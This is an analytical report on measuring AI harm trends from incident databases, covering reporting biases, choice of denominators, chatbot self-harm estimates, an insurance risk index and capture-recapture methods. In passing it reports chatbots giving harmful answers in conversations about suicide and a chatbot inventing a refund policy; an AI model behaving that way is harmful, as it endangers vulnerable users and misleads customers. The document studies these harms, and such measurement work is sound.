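Publicity could affect the reporting of AI incidents in the same way, and an incident database can itself generate the publicity. Abraham and colleagues describe how a post on the AIID's blog called deepfake fraud a "default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* ran an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". After reading such an article, a victim may be more likely to contact a reporter, and an editor more likely to run the story, which can then become another entry in the database. One way to check for this effect is to see whether many of the newly reported events happened before the publicity.

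### Changes in searching and software

A trend can also mislead if editors collected unusually few incidents in its first year. Booth reported that incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, reaching 2.25 times the 2022 number. But the AIID attributes its low intake of reports in 2022 to a limitation in data collection, not to a real decline in incidents. If editors recorded only two-thirds of the 2022 incidents they normally would have, and never added the rest, then with normal collection the 2024 number would be only 1.5 times the 2022 number, a rise of about 22% a year. The two-thirds is a guess, but any shortfall in 2022 makes the later growth look faster than it was.

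Statista's chart has a different weakness because the OECD replaced AIM's software in November 2024, between the chart's 2024 and 2026 figures. According to the OECD, the earlier classifier searched each sentence for an AI incident involving a particular pair of entities, such as a company and a product. The current language models read whole articles, so they may detect incidents that no single sentence describes.

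The years should become more comparable once the OECD finishes re-annotating the older entries. Until then, an analyst could run the old and new programs on the same month of news. If the old one found 100 incidents and the new one found 160, the analyst could multiply the older counts by 1.6, preferably with a separate factor for each type of harm.

### A break in the deepfake record

Abraham and colleagues examined whether deepfake incidents had become more common even after allowing for better tools and greater attention. They used 296 incidents in the AIID from March 2017 to September 2025. The raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023.

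To represent the availability of deepfake tools, they counted the stars that users had given to eight projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star works much like a bookmark. The researchers halved the weight of each star every 24 months, because old tools fall out of use. To represent public attention, they used Google searches for "deepfake". Their model can be written as

expected incidents = tool index × smooth trend over time × effect of Google searches.

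They then compared the actual number of incidents each month with the expected number and used software to find when the typical gap between the two changed. The software placed the change in March 2022. The average gap was higher over the remaining 43 months than before, and the researchers concluded that deepfakes had moved irreversibly to a higher level of risk.

The paper links the break to the release of two free face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion. But both first appeared on GitHub in mid-2023, more than a year after the break, and the paper's appendix calls Roop "the tool that triggered the 2023 viral explosion". Their GitHub stars also count towards the tool index, so their popularity raises the model's expected number of incidents, which by itself would lower the adjusted risk.

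The date of the break is also uncertain. When the researchers reran the analysis with stars losing half their weight every 6 or 12 months, the break moved to February 2022. A rerun with the original interval of 24 months put it in September 2021. With a more sensitive setting, the software divided the series into five periods, with the main jump in January 2023. In that version, the adjusted risk returned almost to its long-term average between February and September 2025, even though the AIID recorded about 13 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the series. The finding that risk stayed high for 43 months therefore depends on how finely the software divides the data.

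The AIID has only about 16 deepfake incidents from the 60 months before the break, so at least 40 of those months had none. The method uses the logarithm of each month's count, and zero has no logarithm. The size of the gap in the months with no incidents therefore depends on what small number the researchers put in place of zero.

It is also hard to judge a policy's effect from so few incidents. Abraham and colleagues report that risk fell significantly after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020, based on the three months before and after. The AIID had about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month at that time, or roughly one in each three-month window, so adding or removing a single incident could create or erase the effect.

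Both stand-ins have problems too. GitHub stars show which projects interest programmers, not how often people use them to deceive others, and the index leaves out commercial services. The researchers also rescaled the index to run from 10 to 100, so it cannot show more than a tenfold increase in tool use, even if the real increase was larger.

Google searches are hard to use as a control because incidents cause people to search. Fake images of Taylor Swift drew worldwide attention in January 2024, and adjusting for searches would remove part of that real event from the trend. The estimated effect is also very imprecise. A typical increase in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% fewer to four times as many. Google's figures also don't capture changes in where editors look for incidents, such as a decision to search Kosovo's newspapers.

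Still, deepfake harm has very probably grown. The average number of recorded incidents rose from about 0.3 a month before March 2022 to 6.5 a month afterwards, and it has not dropped back. Atherton's list for November 2025 to January 2026 has 38 "deepfake" titles, or about 13 a month, although some of those incidents were older. The analysis cannot show how much of the rise in entries comes from growing harm and how much from attention, or that a permanent change began in March 2022.

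### When a stable bias cancels out

People sometimes defend charts like these by arguing that an incomplete database can still show trends, because a bias that stays the same cancels out. Abraham and colleagues make a similar assumption when they leave press attention out of their self-driving analysis, on the grounds that bursts of coverage are short-lived. The argument can be checked by comparing two years:

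entries in year 2 / entries in year 1 = (harms in year 2 / harms in year 1) × (capture probability in year 2 / capture probability in year 1)

If the probability that a database captures a harm stays constant over time, its entries show the true trend in harms, apart from chance variation. This holds however low the probability is, even at 2%.

The total number of recorded incidents can be misleading even when the chance of recording each type of harm stays constant. For example, a database might always record half of robotaxi crashes and 1% of wrongful benefit refusals.

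| | Harms, year 1 | Entries, year 1 | Harms, year 2 | Entries, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi crashes | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Wrongly refused benefits | 1,000 | 10 | 3,000 | 30 |
| Total | 1,100 | 60 | 3,050 | 55 |

Harms almost triple, but entries fall by 8%. The overall capture probability drops from 5.5% to 1.8% because a larger share of the harms is now of a kind the database rarely captures. Separate charts for crashes and benefits would show both trends correctly.

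A large enough rise in entries can show that harms increased even if capture has improved, because no database can capture more than 100% of harms. If a database captured 30% at the start, better capture can multiply its entries by at most 1 / 0.30, or 3.3. A tenfold rise would then mean harms had at least tripled, provided the analyst had removed duplicates. If it captured 10% or less at the start, better capture alone could explain the tenfold rise. Nobody has measured what share of AI-content harms AIM captured in 2020, but a figure below 10% is plausible for harms that include private scams and fake nude images. A rise in deaths from robotaxi crashes would be stronger evidence, because news outlets rarely miss such deaths.

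Editors could search the same newspapers with the same terms every year to test whether the AIID is including a larger share of the incidents they report. If the AIID already had 12 of the 40 incidents found in one year's search and 24 of the 40 found in the next, that share would have doubled. A doubling of the AIID's entries from those newspapers would then not be evidence of more harm.

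## Turning counts into rates of harm

Even a real rise in harm does not show that AI has become more dangerous, because people may be using it more. To calculate a rate of harm, an analyst has to divide the harm by the amount of use. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls finding this denominator the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. Companies publish little about how much people use their systems, and analysts also have to decide what counts as one use.

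### Per output, per decision or per patient

Hospitals use AI to suggest diagnoses, score patients' risks and recommend treatments. A hospital could measure exposure by counting every output the software produces. Santoro points out that a single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, most of them in the background. The hospital could instead count only the decisions in which a clinician responded to an AI recommendation, or every patient encounter in which an AI system was active.

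Suppose that a hospital links 20 injuries to AI in one year and 30 in the next.

| Denominator | Year 1 | Year 2 | Injury rate, year 1 | Injury rate, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI outputs | 1 million | 3 million | 20 per million | 10 per million |
| AI-assisted decisions | 40,000 | 60,000 | 5 per 10,000 | 5 per 10,000 |
| Patient encounters with AI | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10 per 10,000 | 15 per 10,000 |

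The software's developer could truthfully report that the injury rate had halved, even though a patient's chance of injury had risen by half. A hospital administrator deciding whether to keep the software would probably care most about the injury rate per decision, which did not change.

Encounters are the easiest of these to estimate from existing records. Hospitals could count AI-assisted decisions if electronic health records flagged them, but most records don't. Even a perfectly measured rate would not show that AI caused the injuries, because some patients would have been injured anyway. To show that, researchers would need to compare these patients with similar patients treated without AI. Santoro also wants hospitals to calculate rates separately by race, gender and insurance status, since the average rate can fall while the rate for one group rises.

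The choice of denominator matters for chatbots too. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The share who show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot is also about 0.15%, and the two groups overlap somewhat. Per user, the two problems look equally common. Per message, signs of suicidal thoughts are more common (0.05% against 0.03%), though the 0.05% also includes implicit signs.

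Some figures that look like measures of exposure barely measure it. Santoro cites a report that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. That share can hardly rise further, but the number of applicants the software rejects could still double. Employers don't have to disclose that number, and the software's vendors don't report it.

### Four tiers of evidence

Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods, then compare how fast each has grown. They sort the evidence for each estimate into four tiers.

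| Tier | Where the estimate comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An authoritative source | Crash reports that companies must file |
| 2 | A combination of partial sources | Chatbot conversations about self-harm |
| 3 | Experts, who give a plausible range | Wrongful arrests after false facial-recognition matches |
| 4 | No estimate | Any case in which experts disagree or their range is more than a hundredfold |

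The weaker of the two estimates, the count of harms or the amount of use, determines the confidence in the rate. For self-driving cars, the federal crash reports are Tier 1, but the researchers had to piece together the national mileage from industry figures, so their confidence is only medium. They found that crashes per mile fell by about 42% between 2024 and 2025. Part of that fall may come from a rule change in June 2025 that raised the damage threshold for reporting a crash.

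The two trends together place each kind of harm in a category.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

A harm cannot be classified if either trend is unknown or too uncertain. The categories describe only direction, so a "mitigating" harm may still injure more people every year if use is growing faster than the rate is falling. Mengesha and colleagues warn that an already widespread "concentrating" harm may deserve more urgent attention than a rare "escalating" one.

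### Chatbots and self-harm, step by step

Their main example is the question about chatbots and self-harm for which they also searched the databases. Every conversation in which a user in the United States seeks support counts as exposure, and those with a harmful answer also count as harms, whether or not the user is later injured. No source counts these conversations, so the researchers built a Tier 2 estimate in three steps:

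1. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They took 18% of these as American, and scaled up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, which fell from about 75% to 60%. For January 2024 this gives 140 million × 0.18 / 0.75, or about 34 million Americans. For December 2025 they estimated 243 million.
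2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had one relevant conversation each week. That makes about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. They estimated the share of bad answers as 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The drops follow OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August and an update in October. This gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

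Harmful conversations grew by a factor of 1.7 while relevant conversations tripled. The rate fell from 60% (2.4 / 4) to 33% (4 / 12), so the category is "mitigating".

The 0.15% has no effect on this rate. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by the share of bad answers, so dividing harm by the number of conversations gives the average share of bad answers. The rate depends only on step 3 and on how the conversations were spread over the months.

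The totals depend on the 0.15% share, which OpenAI published in October 2025 and the researchers applied to every month since January 2024. If the true share in 2024 was 0.30%, perhaps because early users were more likely to bring personal problems to a chatbot, then there were 8 million relevant conversations that year, 4.8 million of them harmful. The category would still be "mitigating", but harmful conversations would have fallen in 2025 instead of rising. OpenAI warns that its estimates "may change materially" as its methods improve.

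Yearly totals also don't show what happened within 2025. Recalculating month by month from the same inputs gives about 650,000 harmful conversations in July and 130,000 in December, which is roughly the January 2024 level. On these figures, the number of harmful conversations grew for a year and a half and then fell quickly. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a reversal within a period.

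### Test scores used as real-world rates

The shares of bad answers come from OpenAI's tests, which used conversations OpenAI chose because they were likely to produce bad answers. OpenAI says the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The 60% and 33% are therefore poor estimates of the share of real conversations that went wrong, and the true totals may be far below 2.4 and 4 million. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) refers to an "extremely low prevalence" of undesired responses in sensitive situations but gives no figure.

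*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on the gap between tests and real use of Ash, a chatbot that the company Slingshot AI built for mental health support. The paper ran Ash through four published sets of safety tests and then examined 20,000 real conversations. On one set of 30 questions about suicide, Ash gave a direct answer 11% of the time, which the paper counted as a failure when the question was risky. In the real conversations, psychologists confirmed three cases in which a user mentioned a risk of self-injury and received no crisis resources, or 0.38% of the conversations that a language model had flagged as possibly concerning suicide or self-harm.

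The two percentages measure different failures. Ash also ran without its separate safety software in the tests but with it in real use. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI. The psychologists saw only conversations that the language model had flagged and the safety software had not, so they may have missed other failures. The study supports the view that tests overstate everyday failure rates, but it cannot be used to estimate how much they do so for ChatGPT.

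If the tests exaggerate bad answers by the same factor for every version of ChatGPT, the percentage change between versions is still right. But the size of the improvement varies from test to test. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of disallowed answers in one self-harm category fell from 12.6% for the August version of GPT-5 to 6.7% for the October version. On the revised tests that OpenAI published in November, it was 10.7% for both. OpenAI also estimated that undesired answers about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% after the update, which is close to the 60% drop the researchers found, from 20% to 8%.

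The earlier drop, from 60% to 20%, is more doubtful. It compares GPT-5 with GPT-4o, the previous default model, and OpenAI published some of the results only as charts or relative changes. Clinicians who compared answers for OpenAI found 52% fewer undesired ones from the October GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, while the researchers' figures imply 87% fewer. If the October version gave 8% bad answers, a 52% reduction would put GPT-4o at about 17%, not 60%. In a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, the August GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o, producing harmful content in 63 of 120 responses compared with 52, according to the news site Futurism.

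### How sure the classification is

Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation to express their uncertainty. They assumed that the true harm in each year was probably between half and double their estimate, and that exposure was probably within a factor of 1.5 of their estimate. They drew many random values from these ranges and classified each draw. The resulting weights were 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

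With these settings, the rate falls in about 82% of draws, rises in 14% and barely changes in the rest, so the 58.6% is not the probability that the rate fell. The program uses the difference between the first two shares, 68%, as the confidence in the direction and assigns everything above that to "unclassifiable". The published weights are therefore more conservative than the draws.

The program also treats harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers calculated one from the other. If they overestimated the number of users, both figures would be too high by the same factor and the rate would not change. In the simulation, however, errors in exposure shift the rate in almost every draw. The most important uncertainty is about the share of bad answers, and the simulation accounts for it only through the rough factor of two.

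The table repeats the calculation with different shares of bad answers and otherwise the same settings.

| Assumption | Rate, 2024 | Rate, 2025 | Change | Weight on "unclassifiable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published inputs | 60% | 33% | −44% | 32% |
| Other companies' chatbots stayed at 60% | 60% | 43% | −28% | about 58% |
| GPT-4o gave 17% bad answers, as the clinicians' comparison suggests | 17% | 14% | −15% | about 79% |

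The second row matters because the researchers applied OpenAI's scores to every chatbot. By the end of 2025, other companies had about 40% of the traffic. Google, the largest of them, had published no comparable data by May 2026. Character.AI and similar services are smaller but popular with teenagers, and most of the best-known deaths involve teenagers. The rate among teenagers could rise even while the average falls.

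The rate falls in every row, so it is reasonable to believe ChatGPT's answers improved during 2025. But changing either assumption makes "unclassifiable" the most likely result. The claim that chatbots in general became safer for suicidal users rests on one company's tests of its own product.

### What the incident databases added

The lower bound from the databases made almost no difference to this estimate. The simulation discards any draw in which harm is below the recorded number. The AIID's highest figure for 2025 is 110,025, and about 95% of the simulation's draws for that year lie between 2 million and 8 million, so the bound removes almost none of them.

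Mengesha and colleagues note that the database figures at least point in the same direction as their own estimate. But much of the AIID figure comes from the composite entry about an OpenAI statement, probably the same October announcement that supplied the 0.15%. If so, the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the database figure and the estimate partly share a source.

A lower bound would be more useful where databases capture a large share of the harm. If a database held 80 of an estimated 100 deaths, for example, it would rule out any total below 80. For private conversations, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies instead.

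### Attacks and scams without a denominator

Deliberate harms are harder to turn into rates because attackers don't report their attempts, and targets may never notice the ones that fail. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out how many large financial companies suffered data breaches from cyberattacks that used AI. In reports by the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at large financial companies fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's breaches involved companies of unknown size, so the fall at large companies could simply reflect which organisations had shared data with Verizon.

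Verizon's figures also did not separate attacks that used AI from other attacks. The researchers assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks now use AI, which makes the question almost the same as asking about cyberattacks in general.

Exposure was a bigger obstacle. Between 87% and 96% of the recorded incidents at large companies were successful breaches, probably because companies deal with failed attacks internally and don't report them. Using those incidents as the denominator would wrongly suggest that the vast majority of attacks succeed. The researchers estimated that there were 1,500 to 2,500 large financial companies in the world, but they couldn't estimate how often those companies were attacked. They made no classification because they could measure neither trend.

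For investment scams that use deepfakes, some evidence of harm comes from complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds, which rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. How the rate changed depends on the denominator. About 249 million American adults use the internet, a number that has hardly changed, so complaints per internet user rose by about half. But if scammers made four times as many attempts, complaints per attempt fell by more than 60%. The fourfold figure is only an example, though the researchers cite a security-industry claim that deepfakes detected worldwide quadrupled between 2023 and 2024.

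Mengesha and colleagues thought it more likely than not that attempts had grown faster than losses, which would make the scams "mitigating", but they left the scams unclassified because they could not put numbers on either trend. Using the stable number of internet users as the measure of exposure would not have helped, because the written definitions classify a rising rate with steady exposure as "escalating", while the simulation treats any draw with steady exposure as unclassifiable.

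### An index for insurers

Insurers need to know how risk changes with use, because a customer that uses AI ten times as much may have far more accidents while paying the same premium. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tried to build an equivalent of road deaths per mile for the most advanced AI systems. Its incident index averages four series: AIID incidents, lawsuits, OpenAI's safety disclosures and Anthropic's safety disclosures. Its usage index combines user numbers, messages, the amount of data models process, including text, and companies' spending on access to models, which has double weight. Each series is scaled to its 2023 level where that figure was available.

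By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen to 3.77 / 19.26 = 19.6% of the 2023 level. Trout and colleagues also compared individual series.

| Incidents | Usage | Incidents per unit of usage in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident index | Usage index | 19.6% of the 2023 level |
| AIID incidents | Companies' spending on models | 8.7% of the 2023 level |
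| Lawsuits | Companies' spending on models | 12.1% of the 2023 level |
| OpenAI's moderation reports and actions | ChatGPT messages | 87.5% of the 2024 level |

Only the last row uses incident and usage data from the same company, and it shows by far the smallest fall. That rate fell 12.5% in one year, while the main index fell by an average of 56% a year over two years. Trout and colleagues suggest that OpenAI has become better at finding violations, so the true rate may have fallen further.

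Dividing incident counts by usage corrects for exposure but not for incomplete reporting, because the result still depends on the share of harms recorded as well as the harm rate. If the harm rate stayed the same while the share of harms that reached the AIID dropped from 5% to 1%, recorded incidents per unit of usage would fall by 80%. Trout and colleagues suspect that this share is falling. They expect growing public attention to add reports but think that under-reporting "heavily dominates", as individual failures become too ordinary to cover. The share could also be falling because the AIID has a small staff who write entries by hand. Usage grew nineteenfold in two years, and they could not have kept up even if reporters had.

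They believe the company disclosures have the opposite bias, because the disclosures include harms the companies prevented, for example by banning accounts before anyone was hurt. They argue that this inflates the incident index, so the real decline is larger than the measured one. That is true only if prevented harms are a growing share of the disclosures, since scaling each series to its starting level removes any constant excess.

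The usage index is also flawed, because measured usage can rise without people having many more opportunities to be harmed. Newer models process much more text per question as they reason through a problem, and Google's total includes AI features built into ordinary searches.

Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two series each time, and it fell in all but one case. It rose sharply when they used only company disclosures, without the AIID or lawsuits. They attribute this rise partly to missing company data for 2023. The test shows that no single series produces the decline, but it can't rule out a bias that several share. AIID entries and lawsuits, for instance, both depend on someone making a harm public. Trout and colleagues call their result "directional but not definitive". It rests on only three yearly data points and an incident index that mixes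 actual harms, prevented harms and unproven allegations.

The index also gives a chatbot's invented refund policy the same weight as a death. Trout and colleagues think the worst losses are growing, from a refund Air Canada had to honour to lawsuits over deaths that could each settle for millions of dollars. If incidents per unit of usage fell by 80% while the average loss per incident rose tenfold, an insurer's expected loss per unit of usage would double.

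## Estimating unrecorded incidents with capture-recapture

Dividing recorded incidents by usage does not account for harms that nobody recorded. Capture-recapture estimates the number of these harms from the overlap between incomplete lists. Ecologists developed the method to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of the fish in the lake. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) explains that epidemiologists now treat overlapping lists of people like overlapping catches, to correct incomplete disease registries and to estimate the size of hidden groups, such as problem drug users.

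Two incident databases could stand in for the two catches. Incidents in the first database are treated as marked, and the analyst counts how many of the incidents in the second database also appear in the first. Nobody appears to have published such a study of AI incidents, or the number of incidents that any two of the databases share, so the overlaps in the examples below are invented.

### The two-list estimate

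Let N be the true number of incidents, n1 and n2 the numbers in the first and second databases, and m the number in both. Suppose that an incident's presence in the first database makes it neither more nor less likely to be in the second. The share of the second database that also appears in the first should then match the share of all incidents that the first contains:

m / n2 = n1 / N, so N = n1 × n2 / m

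If lists of 300 and 200 incidents have 60 in common, then 30% of the second list is also on the first. The first list therefore probably holds about 30% of all incidents, and the estimated total is 300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000. Together the lists contain 300 + 200 − 60 = 440 different incidents, so about 560 are on neither list.

This formula tends to give too high a total when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when the overlap is zero. Chapman's correction reduces the problem:

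N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 301 × 201 / 61 − 1 = about 991

The correction makes little difference here, but it matters for short lists. If lists of 30 and 20 incidents have only one in common, the simple formula gives 600 and Chapman's gives about 325. Neither estimate is very reliable, because a second shared incident would lower Chapman's to 216.

In the larger example, chance alone produces a 95% confidence interval from about 807 to 1,175. That interval is valid only if four assumptions hold:

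- The lists are independent, so an incident on one is no more or less likely to be on the other.
- Every incident has the same chance of getting onto a given list.
- The analyst matches the records correctly.
- The population is closed, which means that both lists cover the same set of incidents, from the same places and period.

*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French study that compared a hospital's records with reports of side effects, adds that every case must be real and that both sources must define a case the same way. AI incident databases have trouble meeting each of these conditions.

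### Databases that share their sources

The AIID, AIAAIC and AIM all rely heavily on the news, so the same article can easily lead to an entry in more than one of them. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the AIID in May 2024, when it had 657 incidents, and found that its most common source was *The Guardian*, with 143 reports, followed by *The Verge* and *The New York Times*. AIM also gathers articles from major international outlets.

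Shared sources increase the overlap between databases, which lowers the estimated total. If an incident in the first database is twice as likely as the average incident to be in the second, the overlap will be twice as large as it would be for independent lists. The estimate will then be half the true total, so an estimate of 1,000 would mean that 2,000 incidents had occurred. If the incident is five times as likely, the estimate will be a fifth of the true total.

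The databases also share incidents directly. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the AIID's 657 incidents, or about 4%. Jones and colleagues call such cases "precaptured" because they did not enter the second list independently. Suppose the compilers of the first list in the example submit 32 incidents that were missing from the second. The second list grows from 200 to 232 and the overlap from 60 to 92. The estimate then falls from 1,000 to 300 × 232 / 92 ≈ 757, which makes it less accurate even though the second list is more complete.

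An analyst who knows which incidents one database took from the other can remove them from the first database's list before calculating the overlap. The AIID credits those 25 incidents to AIAAIC, so they are easy to find, but the submitters of another 96 are anonymous. AIAAIC keeps its contributors' details private, so outsiders cannot tell how many of its incidents came from the AIID. An editor might also find an incident in the other database and cite only the original newspaper article, leaving no sign of the connection.

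Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If the AIID's editors skipped incidents that AIAAIC already covered, the overlap between the two databases would shrink and the estimate would rise. This seems less likely than the effect of shared news, but a search for incidents that other databases lack would have the same result.

### Visible and hidden incidents

Two databases that share no sources would still give a wrong total if both tended to record the same kinds of incident. Lists of homicides have this problem. They emphasise well-known victims and killings that happen in daylight, in cities and in front of bystanders willing to report them (Human Rights Data Analysis Group [HRDAG], 2015). A killing without those features is more likely to be missing from every list.

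Suppose there are 2,000 AI incidents in a year. Five hundred are visible, like public deepfakes of politicians, and each database independently captures half of them. The other 1,500 are hidden, like wrongly refused loans, and each database captures 5% of them.

| | Incidents | On the first list | On the second list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 500 | 250 | 250 | 125 |
| Hidden | 1,500 | 75 | 75 | 3.75 |
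| Total | 2,000 | 325 | 325 | 128.75 |

The estimate is 325 × 325 / 128.75, or about 820, but the true number is 2,000. Together, the databases contain about 521 different incidents, so an analyst would believe that they had recorded nearly two-thirds of all incidents when they had recorded about a quarter. The overlap is large because it consists almost entirely of visible incidents.

The analyst could do better by estimating the two groups separately. The visible incidents give 250 × 250 / 125 = 500 and the hidden ones give 75 × 75 / 3.75 = 1,500, both of which are correct. But a real overlap has to be a whole number, and the hidden group's would vary by chance. Two shared incidents would give an estimate of about 2,800 hidden incidents, and six would give about 940. Separate estimates therefore remove much of the bias but are much more uncertain. They work only if the analyst can recognise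 what makes incidents hard to find, and if incidents within each group are about equally easy to find.

Capture-recapture can estimate only those unrecorded incidents that could have been recorded, and some harms have no chance of getting onto any list. If faulty software also rejected 10,000 job applicants who never learned that software was involved, and neither database could capture these cases, both lists and their overlap would be unchanged. The estimate would still be 820, although the true number of harms would now be 12,000.

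Unequal visibility and shared news both make the estimate too low, so an analyst might present it as a lower bound on the true total. In the example, "at least 820" is true and a better lower bound than the 521 incidents on the lists. But this works only if the matching and case definitions are right, because errors in either can push the estimate above the true total.

### Missed matches and mismatched lists

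In the earlier example, the lists of 300 and 200 incidents had 60 in common. If the analyst recognises only 40 of those matches, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,500. The 20 missed matches add only 20 duplicates to the combined list but 500 imaginary incidents to the estimated total. Wrong matches have the opposite effect. If the analyst finds 80 matches, 20 of them wrong, the estimate falls to 750.

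Missed matches are likely in the incident databases. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged the three databases, they kept records separate if they were unsure whether the records described the same incident. AIM can also split one harm into several entries, which would inflate the estimate too.

The paper's merged list shows how much an estimate would depend on the overlap. It contains 2,872 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC together, and 6,129 more that came only from AIM. If we treat the AIID and AIAAIC as one list and AIM as the other, AIM's list has 6,129 incidents plus the number shared by both lists, which the paper doesn't report.

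| Invented number of shared incidents | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 500 | about 38,100 |
| 1,000 | about 20,500 |
| 2,000 | about 11,700 |

An analyst who had the real overlap could choose the right row, but the total would still be unreliable. Shared news coverage would make it too low, missed matches would make it too high, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

Studies that combine databases often discard the overlap counts that capture-recapture requires. Of the 1,331 incidents involving children that Jiao and colleagues collected, 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. They removed duplicates, which was right for their purpose, but did not report how many they found between each pair of databases. Future researchers could publish these counts in a short table with almost no extra work.

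The population is also closed only if both lists cover the same incidents, so an analyst might compare the entries for 2025. But AIM uses the date the news report was published, while the AIID tries to use the date the incident happened. A harm from December 2025 that newspapers covered in January 2026 would be in the AIID's list for 2025 but not in AIM's, so the analyst would miss a match and the estimate would rise. Allmendinger and colleagues could establish when the harm began for only 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents, so more than half of the list would still lack a corrected date.

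The lists must also use the same case definition. Suppose the second list in the original example contains 100 hazards as well as its 200 incidents, and the first list excludes hazards. The overlap stays at 60, but the second list now has 300 entries, so the estimate rises to 300 × 300 / 60 = 1,500. An analyst who compared all of AIM's entries with the AIID's would make this mistake.

### What a third list adds

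Two lists provide three counts: incidents only on the first, incidents only on the second, and incidents on both. The analyst needs all three to estimate the total number of incidents and each list's chance of capturing one, so there is no remaining data to test whether the lists are independent.

Three lists give the analyst seven counts, one for each combination of lists an incident can appear on. Among the incidents on the third list, the analyst can check whether those in the first database are more likely than the rest to be in the second. Suppose that a list of court cases contains 100 incidents, of which 40 are in the AIID. If 30 of those 40 are also in AIAAIC, but only 6 of the other 60 are, then being in one database is clearly associated with being in the other.

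Statisticians usually make this kind of adjustment with a log-linear model. The model builds the logarithm of the expected number in each of the seven groups from one term for each list and one for each linked pair of lists. Including every pair uses up all seven numbers, and the estimate of the incidents on no list is then

missed = (on all three × only A × only B × only C) / (only A and B × only A and C × only B and C).

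This formula assumes that the link between any two lists is equally strong among incidents on the third list and incidents not on it, which means that the three-way interaction is zero. Nobody can test this assumption with three lists, because it concerns the incidents on none of them. With a fourth or fifth list, researchers can allow for more complicated links, but they must still make a similar assumption about the interaction among all the lists.

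Jones and colleagues show that direct referrals often violate this assumption and may seriously bias the result. A different model can sometimes accommodate the referrals, but only if the analyst knows how cases pass from one list to another. Adding more lists therefore does not correct for undocumented copying between databases.

A third list would only partly correct the estimate in the example with 500 visible and 1,500 hidden incidents. Suppose that a third database has the same chances of capturing each kind as the first two. On average, each list would have about 130 incidents that are on no other, each pair would share about 66 that are not on the third, and 63 would be on all three. A model that treats the lists as independent gives a total of about 855, though its poor fit would be a sign that they are linked. The formula that allows for a link between every pair gives 63 × 130³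 / 66³ = about 480 missed incidents. Adding the 651 on the lists makes about 1,130, which is closer than the two-list estimate of 820 but still little more than half of the true 2,000.

So a model that fits perfectly can be badly wrong. Worse, very different populations can produce the same seven numbers. Each row in the table below describes a population that does, apart from rounding.

| Visible incidents | Chance of capture per list | Hidden incidents | Chance of capture per list | True total |
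|---|---|---|---|---|
| 445 | 52% | 945 | 10% | 1,390 |
| 500 | 50% | 1,500 | 5% | 2,000 |
| 535 | 49% | 6,313 | 1% | 6,848 |

All three rows fit the data equally well, so no amount of data from these three lists could show which row is right. That depends on how hard the hidden incidents are to capture, which an analyst can learn only from evidence outside the lists.

One well-chosen list can be more useful than several similar ones. Suppose the third list captures 10% of both visible and hidden incidents. It would contain 200 incidents, about 52 of which would be among the 521 in the first two databases. Treating those two databases as a single list gives an estimate of 521 × 200 / 52, or about 2,000, which is the true total. This works whatever the bias of the first two databases, as long as the third list does not share it.

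### The record in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have used capture-recapture for decades and have argued about its limits for almost as long. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 1993 paper by McCarty and colleagues for the principle of separating exposure from the rate of harm. That paper proposed using capture-recapture to correct disease rates for cases that surveillance had missed, a step Mengesha and colleagues did not take. Ernest Hook and Ronald Regal reviewed the method and its limitations in 1995, and *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) still cites their review when describing uses in public health.

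Researchers still use the method partly because the alternatives are also poor. *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* explains that surveys seriously undercount rare and stigmatised groups. A survey that asked people whether someone had blackmailed them with fake nude images would probably undercount victims too.

Tuberculosis registers show how much the quality of the results can vary. *Completeness of tuberculosis (TB) notification* linked registers in six European countries. In Denmark, doctors had officially notified the authorities of 379 of the 384 cases found across three registers, which left little doubt that Danish notification worked well.

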